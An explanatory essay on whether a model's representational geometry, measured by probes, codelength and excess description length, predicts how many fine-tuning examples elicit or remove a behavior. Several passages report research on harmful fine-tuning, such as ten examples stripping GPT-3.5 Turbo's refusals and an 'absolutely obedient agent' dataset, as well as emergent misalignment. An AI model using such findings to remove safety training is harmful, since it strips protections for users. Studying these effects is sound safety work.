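# Does the geometry of a model's representations predict how few examples fine-tuning needs to bring out or remove a behavior?

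## What is being predicted, and from what

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained AI model on a smaller set of examples, chosen to change how the model behaves. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a coding assistant, or to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The number of examples needed varies widely. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The model then gave the worst possible answer to 88.8% of harmful test requests, up from 1.8%. Those ten examples undid safety training that had used thousands or millions of data points.

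Other changes are nearer the upper end. "Emergent misalignment" is a broad turn toward bad conduct after training on one narrow kind of bad data. Researchers study it with large datasets. Those in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) have 5,000 to 6,000 examples each, though fewer might be enough. Repairing such a model can take even more. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test after 10,000 corrective examples.

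A company about to publish a model's weights, or to sell fine-tuning as a service, would like to measure something in the model before any fine-tuning and predict whether removing its refusals will take ten examples or thousands. One candidate is the way concepts are laid out inside the model.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training program repeatedly runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the correct tokens low probability. It then calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly. Each update is called a gradient step,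 and the learning rate sets its size.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and gains most of its knowledge. Safety training then teaches it to refuse some requests, partly through demonstrations of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The developer, or anyone else with access to the model, can fine-tune it further at any time. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals, whether by design or by accident.

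Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula for each adapted weight matrix as W′ = W + γBA, where W is the original matrix, γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices. The inner dimension that B and A share is called the rank, and it can be as low as 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192.

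### Representations, directions and probes

A model processes text layer by layer, and each layer produces a new list of numbers. This list, the vector of internal activations at a given layer, is the text's representation at that layer. Because the list contains thousands of numbers, each text is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the geometry of the representations is how these points are arranged. Subtracting the average representation of harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in that space. A direction is a direction for some property if texts with more of that property lie further along it.

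A linear probe is the standard instrument for finding out. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, defined it for image-recognition networks as

softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the representation, W is a matrix with one row for each label, and b is a list of offsets. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probe defines a flat boundary through the space of representations and a direction perpendicular to it. Training adjusts only W and b, which belong to the probe and not to the model. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it.

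From here on, readability means how accurately a linear probe recovers a concept from a model's representations before fine-tuning. It measures how conveniently information is arranged more than how much information there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. A later layer of a network cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, but in the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The intervening layers had discarded some information and made the rest easier for a linear probe to use.

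A probe's accuracy in reading a concept does not show that training put the concept in the model's representations. On a simple handwritten-digit task, Alain and Bengio found that a network's random, untrained layers already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

### The example count

The thing to be predicted also needs a definition. The example count is the smallest number of distinct training examples at which a behavior passes a stated threshold under a stated training procedure. In symbols, with θ₀ for the starting weights, Dₙ for a set of n examples, T for the training procedure, S for the score on a test and τ for the threshold:

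n* = the smallest n for which S(T(θ₀, Dₙ)) ≥ τ

Changing any of these symbols can change the answer, and changing the threshold alone can change it a lot. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of different sizes, and the rate of worst-possible answers was 88.8% with ten examples, 87.0% with fifty and 91.8% with a hundred. Ten or fewer examples are therefore enough if the threshold is 85%, but fifty were not enough if it is 90%.

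The number of passes over the data matters as much. Qi and colleagues wrote another set of ten examples, none of them overtly harmful, that gave the model a new identity as an absolutely obedient agent. The rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five, and 87.3% after ten. Someone who set the threshold at 50% and stopped after five passes would have concluded that ten examples are not enough.

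Repeating a small dataset can even work better than training once on a larger one. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 gradient steps. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200 examples. Some of this gain came from finishing more answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. The models finished only 24% of their answers after a single pass, against 89% after 32 passes. More passes did not always help, and the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 29.1% with eight passes but 12.4% with 128.

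The learning rate is easy to get wrong when comparing fine-tuning methods. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a study that used the same rate for both would find that they need different numbers of examples for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. The choice of which weights to train also matters. LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, than when applied to the MLP layers, which process each position separately. This was also true on small datasets, and attention-only LoRA still did worse when the number of trainable parameters was equal.

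The effect of more training also depends on the examples themselves. Kopiczko and colleagues compared training on solutions written by a small model with training on solutions written by a larger one. When they quadrupled the training budget, the best share of problems solved in at least one of several tries rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with the larger model's solutions, but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with the smaller model's.

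The number of examples needed also depends on the test. After ten thousand repair examples, the GPT-4o model in *Conditional misalignment* gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt resembled its old coding data, misaligned answers were ten times as common, though still rare at 0.41%. A predicted example count therefore means little unless the test, the threshold and the full training recipe are specified.

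### Examples, steps, parameters and bits

People often say "a tiny amount of fine-tuning" without saying which quantity was small. Suppose one run trains on ten examples for five epochs and another trains on fifty examples for one epoch, both in batches of ten with yes-or-no labels. Both runs take five gradient steps, but the labels provide at most 10 bits of information in the first run and 50 in the second.

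| | Ten examples, five passes | Fifty examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 10 | 50 |
| Gradient steps | 5 | 5 |
| Trainable parameters | the same | the same |
| Most information the labels can carry | 10 bits | 50 bits |

The computation is equal, but the example counts differ by a factor of five. The left-hand column matches how Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, an open model from Meta, with ten examples and five gradient steps, although their examples had full written answers instead of yes-or-no labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which training on one mathematics problem raised scores across a whole benchmark. One example can supply many training steps there because the model can try the same problem repeatedly. Part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers.

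The number of trainable parameters can also differ from the number of bits a model has to learn. Reinforcement learning gives roughly one bit per attempt, which is whether the attempt was right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it had at most about 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-1 adapter for the same model has 3 million trainable parameters. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize random sequences of tokens, which no model can compress, and found that they could store 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on the adapter's size and position.

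These figures make it unlikely that storage space explains the puzzle. Encoding text with a language model takes around one bit per token, so ten answers of 300 tokens take about 3,000 bits, which would fit many times over into the smallest adapter in common use. Five thousand such answers, at 1.5 million bits, would probably fit as well. Adapters can also behave the same while storing different amounts of information. When Tan and colleagues trained adapters to the same accuracy on three-digit addition, those trained on demonstrations stored about three times as many bits specific to the training examples as those trained with reinforcement learning.

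### Codelength, and why readable is not the same as extractable

Readability records how well a probe does at the end of its training. It leaves out how much work it took to get there, and an example count is about the work. Codelength puts a number on it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it with two people. Alice has a set of texts with their labels, Bob has the texts only, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. They start with identical copies of a classifier. Alice encodes the first label using the classifier's prediction, which costs −log₂ p bits if the classifier gave the true label probability p. Both then train their copies on that label, and Alice sends the next one using the improved classifier. The codelength is the total:

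L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, everything sent before i)

(In practice the labels go out in blocks, because retraining after each one would be slow.) Without any learning, n labels of K kinds cost n log₂ K bits, so eight yes-or-no labels cost eight bits. Here are two invented learners, with the probability each gives to the true label:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
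| Fast learner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 5.6 |

Both finish at 0.95, and a test given at the end could not tell them apart. The codelengths differ by a factor of two.

Voita and Titov found a stronger form of the same result in real representations. They trained classifiers on the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model, to predict either each word's real part of speech or a random one assigned to each word type. Accuracy was higher on the random labels, 96.3% against 93.7%. But codelength was also higher for the random labels, at 302,000 bits against 173,000 for the real ones, because the classifier needed far more data to memorize them. Researchers still use the measure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) restates the formula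 for probes.

Extractability is how little data and effort a classifier needs to learn a feature, measured by codelength. The classifier can be nonlinear, and the model's own parameters can be trained along with it. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) computed extractability while training all the parameters, which makes it much closer to fine-tuning than an ordinary probe is. A concept can be easy to extract or linearly readable without being both. For example, if a concept is present exactly when one of two features is present without the other, a linear probe on those two features fails because no flat boundary separates the cases, but a small nonlinear classifier may learn the rule quickly. Conversely, a linear probe may reach high accuracy only after thousands of labels, in which case the concept is readable but takes a lot of data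 to extract.

Codelength shares one weakness with the example count. It depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data, so a different learning rate gives a different number of bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) stress this dependence in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their measure, excess description length, is the codelength minus the bits that the finished model would still need for the same number of new labels.

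### Three things called geometry

"The geometry of the model" can mean the arrangement of its representations, which is where probes work: which texts lie close together, and which concepts have a direction of their own. It can also mean the geometry of its weights. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with billions of dimensions, fine-tuning is a journey from one point to another, and a rank-1 adapter restricts the routes. Some directions of travel may damage refusals much more than others do. The geometry of the loss, finally, is the shape of a surface over the space of weights, whose height at each point is the loss on some dataset. For a small change δ in the weights,

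L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the slope and H is a matrix that describes the curvature. In a sharply curved direction a short step can change the loss a great deal, and in a flat one the weights can travel far with little effect. Each dataset has its own surface over the same weights, so a direction can be flat for a model's general abilities and steep for its refusals.

The three are connected, because when training updates a weight matrix, each position in the text contributes a change that is the product of the representation that entered the layer and an error signal passed back from the output. Representations therefore help shape the route through weight space. But a probe doesn't measure the error signal, and it also leaves out properties of the representation that matter for learning. Suppose we shrink a layer's representations to a tenth of their size and enlarge the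 next weight matrix tenfold. The model's output and the accuracy of the best linear probe stay the same. Yet one plain gradient step on that matrix now moves its output only a hundredth as far, so two models with the same probe accuracy can learn at very different speeds.

Whether this matters much in real models is a question for experiment, and researchers have three different expectations. The first is that a behavior takes few examples when the model already has a linearly readable direction for the concept behind it, because training then only has to connect that direction to the output. The second is that a frozen model gives no reliable sign of whether an ability is hidden or missing, so one has to fine-tune the model and count the bits required. The third is that the number of examples depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around the trained weights, regardless of what a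 probe can find in the representations.

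## The view that linearly readable concepts need fewer examples

Suppose a model's representations already contain a strong direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and its refusals depend on that direction. To remove the refusals, fine-tuning would only have to find the direction and change how the output depends on it. Changing a behavior whose concept has no such direction would take more examples, because training would have to create one first.

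A counting argument suggests how few examples might be enough. Suppose a model has a million candidate directions and exactly one fits the new task. Each yes-or-no label rules out about half the remaining candidates, so an ideal learner finds the right one after about 20 labels, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A learner without candidates has to estimate the direction from scratch, which means 4,096 numbers in a 4,096-dimensional space.

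Gradient descent does not work through a list of candidates, but its first step already points somewhere useful. Take a frozen model and add a new linear output whose weights w all start at zero. Each training example has a representation hᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. Under the usual logistic loss, one gradient step changes the weights by an amount proportional to

Σ yᵢhᵢ

With equal numbers of examples from each class, this sum points from one class's average representation to the other's. How well the new output works then depends on how accurately a few examples locate those two averages, and that accuracy depends on the geometry of the representations.

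### Four quantities that predict few-shot error

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) set out to explain mathematically how people learn to recognize a new kind of object from one or two pictures. They used a method called prototype learning, which leaves the network unchanged and averages its representations of m examples from each class. Each new input is then assigned to the class with the nearer average.

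In their theory, the representations of a concept's examples form a cloud, roughly an ellipsoid, with a center and a width in each direction. When the learner has to tell class a from class b, its error on inputs from class a is H(SNR), where H is the upper tail of the normal distribution. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 means 50% error, 1 means 16%, and 2 means 2.3%. The main terms of the ratio are

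SNR = ½ · [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a·m) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²]

| Quantity | What it measures | Effect on the error for class a |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, ‖Δx₀‖² | Squared distance between the two centers, relative to the spread of cloud a | Lowers it |
| Bias, R_b²/R_a² − 1 | How much wider cloud b is than cloud a | Raises it if cloud a is the wider one |
| Dimension, D_a | Number of directions in which cloud a varies substantially | Lowers it |
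| Signal-noise overlap, ‖Δx₀·U_a‖² and ‖Δx₀·U_b‖² | How much the clouds vary along the line joining their centers | Raises it |

The dimension is (ΣRᵢ²)²/ΣRᵢ⁴, where Rᵢ is the cloud's width in direction i. A cloud with 100 equal widths has dimension 100, while a cloud stretched almost entirely along one line has a dimension close to 1. The bias toward one concept can be severe. After one picture of each flower, the learner correctly identified 87% of prairie gentians when the alternative was plumbago, but only 44% of plumbagos, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

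As m grows, the bias, the dimension term and the overlap with cloud b all shrink toward zero, leaving only the signal and the overlap with cloud a. So the properties that matter with five examples partly differ from those that matter with five thousand. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, found a similar split for a broader family of tasks. More data weakened the effects of dimension and total signal, but could not remove the error from variables that shared directions with each other or with noise.

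Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on ResNet-50, an image network trained on 1,000 kinds of object. They used 1,000 other kinds that it had not been trained on, such as coatis and numbats. Prototype learning distinguished two new kinds with 92.0% accuracy after one picture of each, and 98.6% after five. With raw pixels, or with the representations of an untrained network, accuracy was only about 50 to 65%. The researchers then estimated the four quantities for each pair and used the formula to predict the error. The measured errors were close to the predictions for pairs ranging from two species of gull to a gull and a pizza. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) shows the same agreement with one, two and five examples. The formula also worked on recordings from 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

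It holds for more abstract concepts too. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four kinds of network on 35 rules about rows of images, such as "all the objects have the same shape", and tested them on five rules left out of training. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones in all four. Differences in signal explained most of the differences in performance between types of rule, whereas dimension was not consistently related to performance. In the network with the lowest error, signal rose a great deal during training and dimension fell.

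This is good evidence that measurements on a frozen network can forecast what a few examples will achieve. The forecasts require enough labeled inputs to estimate each cloud's center and widths, but a developer with a large collection of harmful and harmless requests would already have those. The harder problem for the readability view is that it uses only one number, a probe's final accuracy, while the theory requires four.

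### Equal final accuracy, different example counts

Take two classes whose representations vary equally in D directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their means are a distance s apart, and a prototype learner gets m examples of each class. The ratio is then approximately

SNR ≈ s² / (2√(s² + 2D/m))

The s² under the root comes from the variation of new inputs along the line between the means, which more training data can't reduce. The 2D/m comes from errors in the two estimated means. Each estimate is slightly off in each of the D directions, and the effects of these errors add up.

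(Half of the 2D/m is the dimension term in Sorscher's formula. The other half is an overlap between the noise of the two classes, which appears in the fuller formula that Kishida sets out in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*. The short formula omits it because it is usually small, but here both classes vary in exactly the same directions.)

With s = 4, the errors are:

| Examples per class | 100 noisy directions | 1,000 noisy directions |
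|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 29.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A fully trained probe is right 97.7% of the time in both columns. Yet reaching about 9% error takes 10 examples per class with 100 noisy directions, and 100 examples with 1,000. (The approximation drops two small terms, which would raise the 9.1% at ten examples to 9.9%.) Solving the formula for m shows why. If z is the signal-to-noise ratio that the target error requires,

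m ≈ 8Dz² / (s²(s² − 4z²))

The example count is proportional to D, while the final accuracy depends only on s.

The formula also supports part of the readability view, because a stronger direction requires far fewer examples. With 1,000 noisy directions, increasing s from 4 to 8 lowers the number needed for 9% error from 100 per class to about four. But final accuracy is a poor measure of strength once it nears 100%. Reaching 9% error takes about 14 examples per class at s = 6, over three times as many as at s = 8, yet the fully trained probes are right 99.87% and 99.997% of the time, respectively. Each would probably make at most one mistake on a test of 500 texts.

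The probe's learning curve contains the missing information. If you trained the probe on ten examples per class and then on a hundred, you would immediately see a difference between the two columns of the table. Codelength would also distinguish them.

Statisticians have known about the underlying problem for some time. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, showed that a simple classifier can do no better than guessing even when the classes are perfectly separable, because errors in the estimated centers accumulate over many dimensions. According to *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), avoiding this requires the signal level times √(n/p) to exceed some constant, where n is the number of samples and p the number of dimensions. The worked example behaves the same way when data are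 scarce, with a ratio roughly proportional to s²√(m/D).

### When more dimensions help, and when they hurt

Extra dimensions lower the error in Sorscher's theory and raise it in the worked example. The reason is that the two calculations keep different things constant. Sorscher and colleagues measure the distance between the centers relative to a cloud's total spread. If the total stays the same while the number of directions grows, each direction gets a smaller share of the noise. Writing S for the squared distance in their units, s² equals S·D, and the example's formula becomes

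SNR ≈ S√D / (2√(S + 2/m))

This grows with the square root of D. In the worked example, by contrast, each extra direction adds its own full amount of noise, so the total spread grows.

With 100 directions, s = 4 and ten examples per class, the error is 9%. With 1,000 directions, it rises to 29% if the noise in each direction stays the same, but falls below 0.01% if the total spread stays the same. So a layer's dimension alone doesn't predict how many examples are needed. One also has to measure how far apart the classes are and how much noise there is.

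High dimension has a drawback even in Sorscher's setting. Li and colleagues explain that a linear classifier can separate fewer concepts in the same layer when their clouds are wider and higher-dimensional. In the image networks, the last few layers pushed the clouds further apart and lowered their dimension.

A learner can also avoid the noise by ignoring most directions, provided it ignores the right ones. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Optimal Representation Size*, using a simple model of pretraining followed by linear probing. Pretraining finds the directions in which unlabeled data vary most and keeps some fraction of them. A linear regression then learns the new task from labeled data, using only the directions kept. Keeping very few directions works best when unlabeled data are plentiful and labels are few, while keeping nearly all of them works best when unlabeled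 data are scarce or labels are plentiful. For some amounts of labeled and unlabeled data, an extra unlabeled example reduces the error more than an extra labeled one.

These gains depend on the new task using directions in which the data vary a lot. Njaradi and colleagues probed for positive or negative sentiment in Pythia, a family of small language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. With 2,000 labels, later checkpoints did best when fewer directions were kept, as the theory predicts. With only about 100 labels, the best number of directions was high again. They attribute this to weak alignment between sentiment and the dominant directions. A concept that is easy to read with enough labels can therefore still lie along a minor direction, which is hard to find with few labels.

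### Reusing features and learning new ones

All of these results hold the representations fixed, but fine-tuning can change them. Whether it does depends on the weights pretraining produces, and two related theories describe this dependence in a network simple enough to solve exactly. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) developed the earlier theory in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) extended it to a wider range of starting weights in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, and derived how the error falls as the fine-tuning dataset grows.

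The network multiplies each input feature by a first-layer weight and then by an output weight, and adds up the results. The product of the two weights is the feature's overall weight, β. Subtracting a second copy of the network allows negative values. Pretraining leaves the useful features with larger first-layer weights. The researchers then reset the output weights and train the network on the new task until it fits every example. With few examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly. According to the theory, gradient descent reaches the set with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on each feature can depend on how heavily pretraining used it.

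The penalty takes different forms depending on the size of the weights at the start of each stage.

| What fine-tuning does | Penalty it minimizes | Starting weights that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses old features with little change | Σ β² / \|β from pretraining\| | Small overall, larger in the first layer than in the output layer |
| Learns a few features, whether old or new | Σ \|β\| | Much smaller in the first layer than in the output layer, with a small output reset |
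| Spreads weight over all features and gains nothing from pretraining | Σ β² | Large overall, or large output weights after the reset |
| Favors old features and picks out a few of them | Between the first two | Small overall, with an intermediate balance between layers |

An invented case shows why reuse can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose two features have weights of 1 and 0.01 from pretraining, and the only fine-tuning example has both features equal to 1 and a correct answer of 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example. Under the reuse penalty, fine-tuning gives the first feature a weight of 0.99 and the second 0.01. This nearly solves the task if it depends on the first feature, but if it depends on the second, the network is almost entirely wrong and needs another example in which the two features differ. Under the penalty that ignores pretraining, each feature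 gets a weight of 0.5.

Anguita and colleagues proved that a network cannot combine the strongest possible bias toward reusing old features with the strongest possible bias toward using only a few. A network that fully reuses its features spreads its weight over all of them in proportion to their old importance, so it needs more examples to learn a new task that uses only two or three. Lippl and Lindsey call the compromise in the table's last row "nested feature selection", and it works well when the new task depends on a small subset of the features learned in pretraining.

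The theory gives another reason why probe accuracy can mislead. The balance of starting weights between the layers can change how many fine-tuning examples the network needs, even though it doesn't change the function that the network learns in pretraining. It also doesn't change what a linear probe with unlimited data could read from the first layer, as long as no weight is zero.

Calculations that assume frozen features can underestimate or overestimate how well full fine-tuning does. In simulations with 1,000 input features, Lippl and Lindsey gave the pretraining task and the new task 40 relevant features each. When the tasks shared 20 or 30 of them, full fine-tuning did better than training only the output weights, because it could learn the missing features. When the tasks shared all 40, full fine-tuning had no advantage, and in a nonlinear network it did worse.

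Experiments on larger networks give the theory some support, but the evidence is limited. Anguita and colleagues trained an image network on 98 of the 100 categories in a standard dataset, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Starting with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the settings did not always rank in the expected order. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking the weights after pretraining helped one image network but harmed a vision transformer, which is closer in design to a language model. They suggest that the transformer was already in the favorable regime. Neither team could control how many features the old and new tasks shared, the quantity that matters most in the theory.

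### Where strong directions come from

If strong directions reduce the number of examples needed, it would help to know which concepts have them. How often a concept appears in the pretraining data seems to matter a lot. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. They count a relation as linear if a single linear map, fitted on eight examples, can replace the model's own computation. They test a map by using it to edit a representation, such as that of Miles Davis, and checking whether the model then names a different musician's instrument.

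The success rate of these edits correlated with how often the two halves of a fact appeared together in the pretraining data (0.82). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, it made little difference whether a relation reached this count early or late in pretraining.

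If the readability view is right, common concepts should therefore need fewer fine-tuning examples than rare ones. Merullo and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they left non-factual relations for later work. They also counted how often pairs appeared in existing datasets without varying those frequencies, so common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

One of their exceptions fits the view poorly. Stars and the constellations that contain them appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits succeeded 44% of the time. Yet with five examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time. This shows that a few examples can bring out knowledge that has no good linear map, although prompting is not fine-tuning. The opposite happened at one checkpoint during training, when edits succeeded 65% of the time for the relation between foods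 and their countries, but the model's accuracy with five examples was only 42%.

### From a classifier to a behavior

The main gap in the theoretical case is that its most precise results concern classifiers trained on fixed features. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the layers that produce the representations, so the representations change while the model learns to use them. Theories of feature reuse allow for this, but they assume that the output weights are reset first. Fine-tuning a language model starts from its existing output weights and any existing connection between a concept and what the model writes. That connection could make a behavior much quicker to change than the concept's geometry alone would suggest.

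The goal is also different, because a classifier only needs one score to fall on the right side of a boundary, while a language model has to choose every token of an answer, often hundreds of them. A direction that a probe reads perfectly may have little influence on those choices. Experiments on language models have found correlations between probe measurements and fine-tuning results, but none of these theories derives such a link for generated text.

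A prototype learner also needs examples of both classes, because it uses the difference between their averages, but Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples all showed compliance. A model can fit such data by becoming more likely to comply with every request, without using the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

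## The view that only training reveals what is latent

A model that fails a test may lack the ability or may have it and not use it, and its answers look the same either way. Donoway and colleagues start from this difficulty. They distinguish elicitation, where fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, where fine-tuning adds one it lacks. On this view, elicitation takes few examples and teaching takes many. To tell which one a behavior requires, you give the model a small, restricted amount of training and measure how much it has to learn.

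A probe on a frozen model may show that the representations separate buggy code from working code, but recognizing a bug is easier than fixing one. Fine-tuning is a broader test because it covers the whole process from prompt to written answer. Unlike a probe, it changes the model, but a developer can always train a copy.

### Excess description length

Codelength, the number of bits it takes to send a dataset's labels using a model that learns as it goes, includes some bits that have nothing to do with learning. If a task is partly unpredictable, even a finished model needs some bits for every label. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

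EDL = Σ [loss on example i before its update − final test loss]

The sum runs over the n training examples. The final test loss is the trained model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Both losses are in bits.

Suppose Alice, the sender in the explanation of codelength, has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob, the receiver, to have it. She can send only the labels instead of billions of weights, and Bob ends up with an identical model. The number of bits she sends is the codelength. If Bob later receives new labels of the same kind, each will still take about as many bits as the final test loss. The EDL is the codelength minus the bits needed for the same number of new labels. It measures how much information the model gained that is useful for new examples.

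Random labels show how EDL differs from codelength. A thousand coin flips take about 1,000 bits to send. A large model can memorize them all, but each new flip still takes 1 bit, so the EDL is about zero. It can be negative if training makes the model worse on new examples.

Alice sends no extra bits when Bob makes more passes over the data, because he already has the labels, but those passes can raise the EDL by lowering the final test loss. Qi and colleagues' obedient-agent examples needed repeated passes to work, but Alice would have needed the same number of bits to send them however many passes followed.

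For example, two models might each train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, with the loss starting at 1 bit per label and ending at 0.05. The quick model's loss drops to 0.05 after the first example. Only that example has a loss above the final value, so the EDL is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 bits. The slow model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its excess over the final loss averages half of 0.95, or 0.475 bits, so the EDL is 1,000 × 0.475 = 475 bits.

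The total is easy to misread when training stops early. Here are the same two models after different numbers of labels, with the test loss taken at the point where training stopped:

| Labels | Quick model, total bits | Quick model, bits per label | Slow model, total bits | Slow model, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 4.8 | 0.048 |
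| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 475 | 0.475 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 475 | 0.048 |

After ten labels, the slow model has the lower EDL because it has learned almost nothing. A low total EDL therefore suggests a latent ability only if performance has also improved. The trend in EDL per label is more informative. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per label to fall from the start when training elicits an ability, as in the quick model, and to rise before falling when training teaches one, as in the slow model.

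They explain the rise with an invented task that has K separate concepts. The learner predicts well only on concepts it has already met, and knowing a concept saves Δ bits on each of its labels. After n random examples, the expected EDL per example is

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

This peaks when n is about 1.79K. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 179 examples, when the learner has met about 83 of the concepts. Meeting all 100 takes about 519 examples on average, because most examples near the end repeat concepts the learner already knows. Someone who located the peak could estimate how many concepts training had to supply, and so roughly how many more examples it would need. But real tasks do not divide into equal and independent concepts, and Donoway and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration.

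Formatting also makes the curve harder to interpret. A model may be able to work out a sum but write "12" where the expected output is "The answer is 12". It learns the format quickly, and the bits it absorbs in doing so can hide the pattern that teaching is expected to produce. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

### A hundred parameters, or one example

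If an ability is already in the model, a very small change should be enough to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) by limiting fine-tuning to a set number of randomly chosen weights. They measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning this recovered. If full fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 80%, recovering half the gap means reaching 60%.

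Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A logistic curve, which climbs steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends, fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share recovered. The fit held across model families, model sizes and types of task.

A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits, so it seems unlikely that training wrote a complex new skill into them. The weights were also chosen at random, so the researchers had not selected ones that already controlled the behavior. Still, half is the best case for so few parameters, and reaching 95% took roughly a hundred times as many. Some of the early gain may also come from better formatting, which pretrained models often get wrong. And a training run could still use thousands of examples to find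 good values for a hundred weights.

*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much information models take from their training data, which is closer to the example count. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large fraction of the model's best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and reading comprehension to instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

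Donoway and colleagues suggest that one example can do so much because it settles which of several things the model should do. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one demonstration shows which kind of answer to give. Choosing among a million possibilities takes about 20 bits. A yes-or-no label can supply that many only if the model had given that label almost no probability beforehand, but a written answer of a few hundred tokens usually carries far more.

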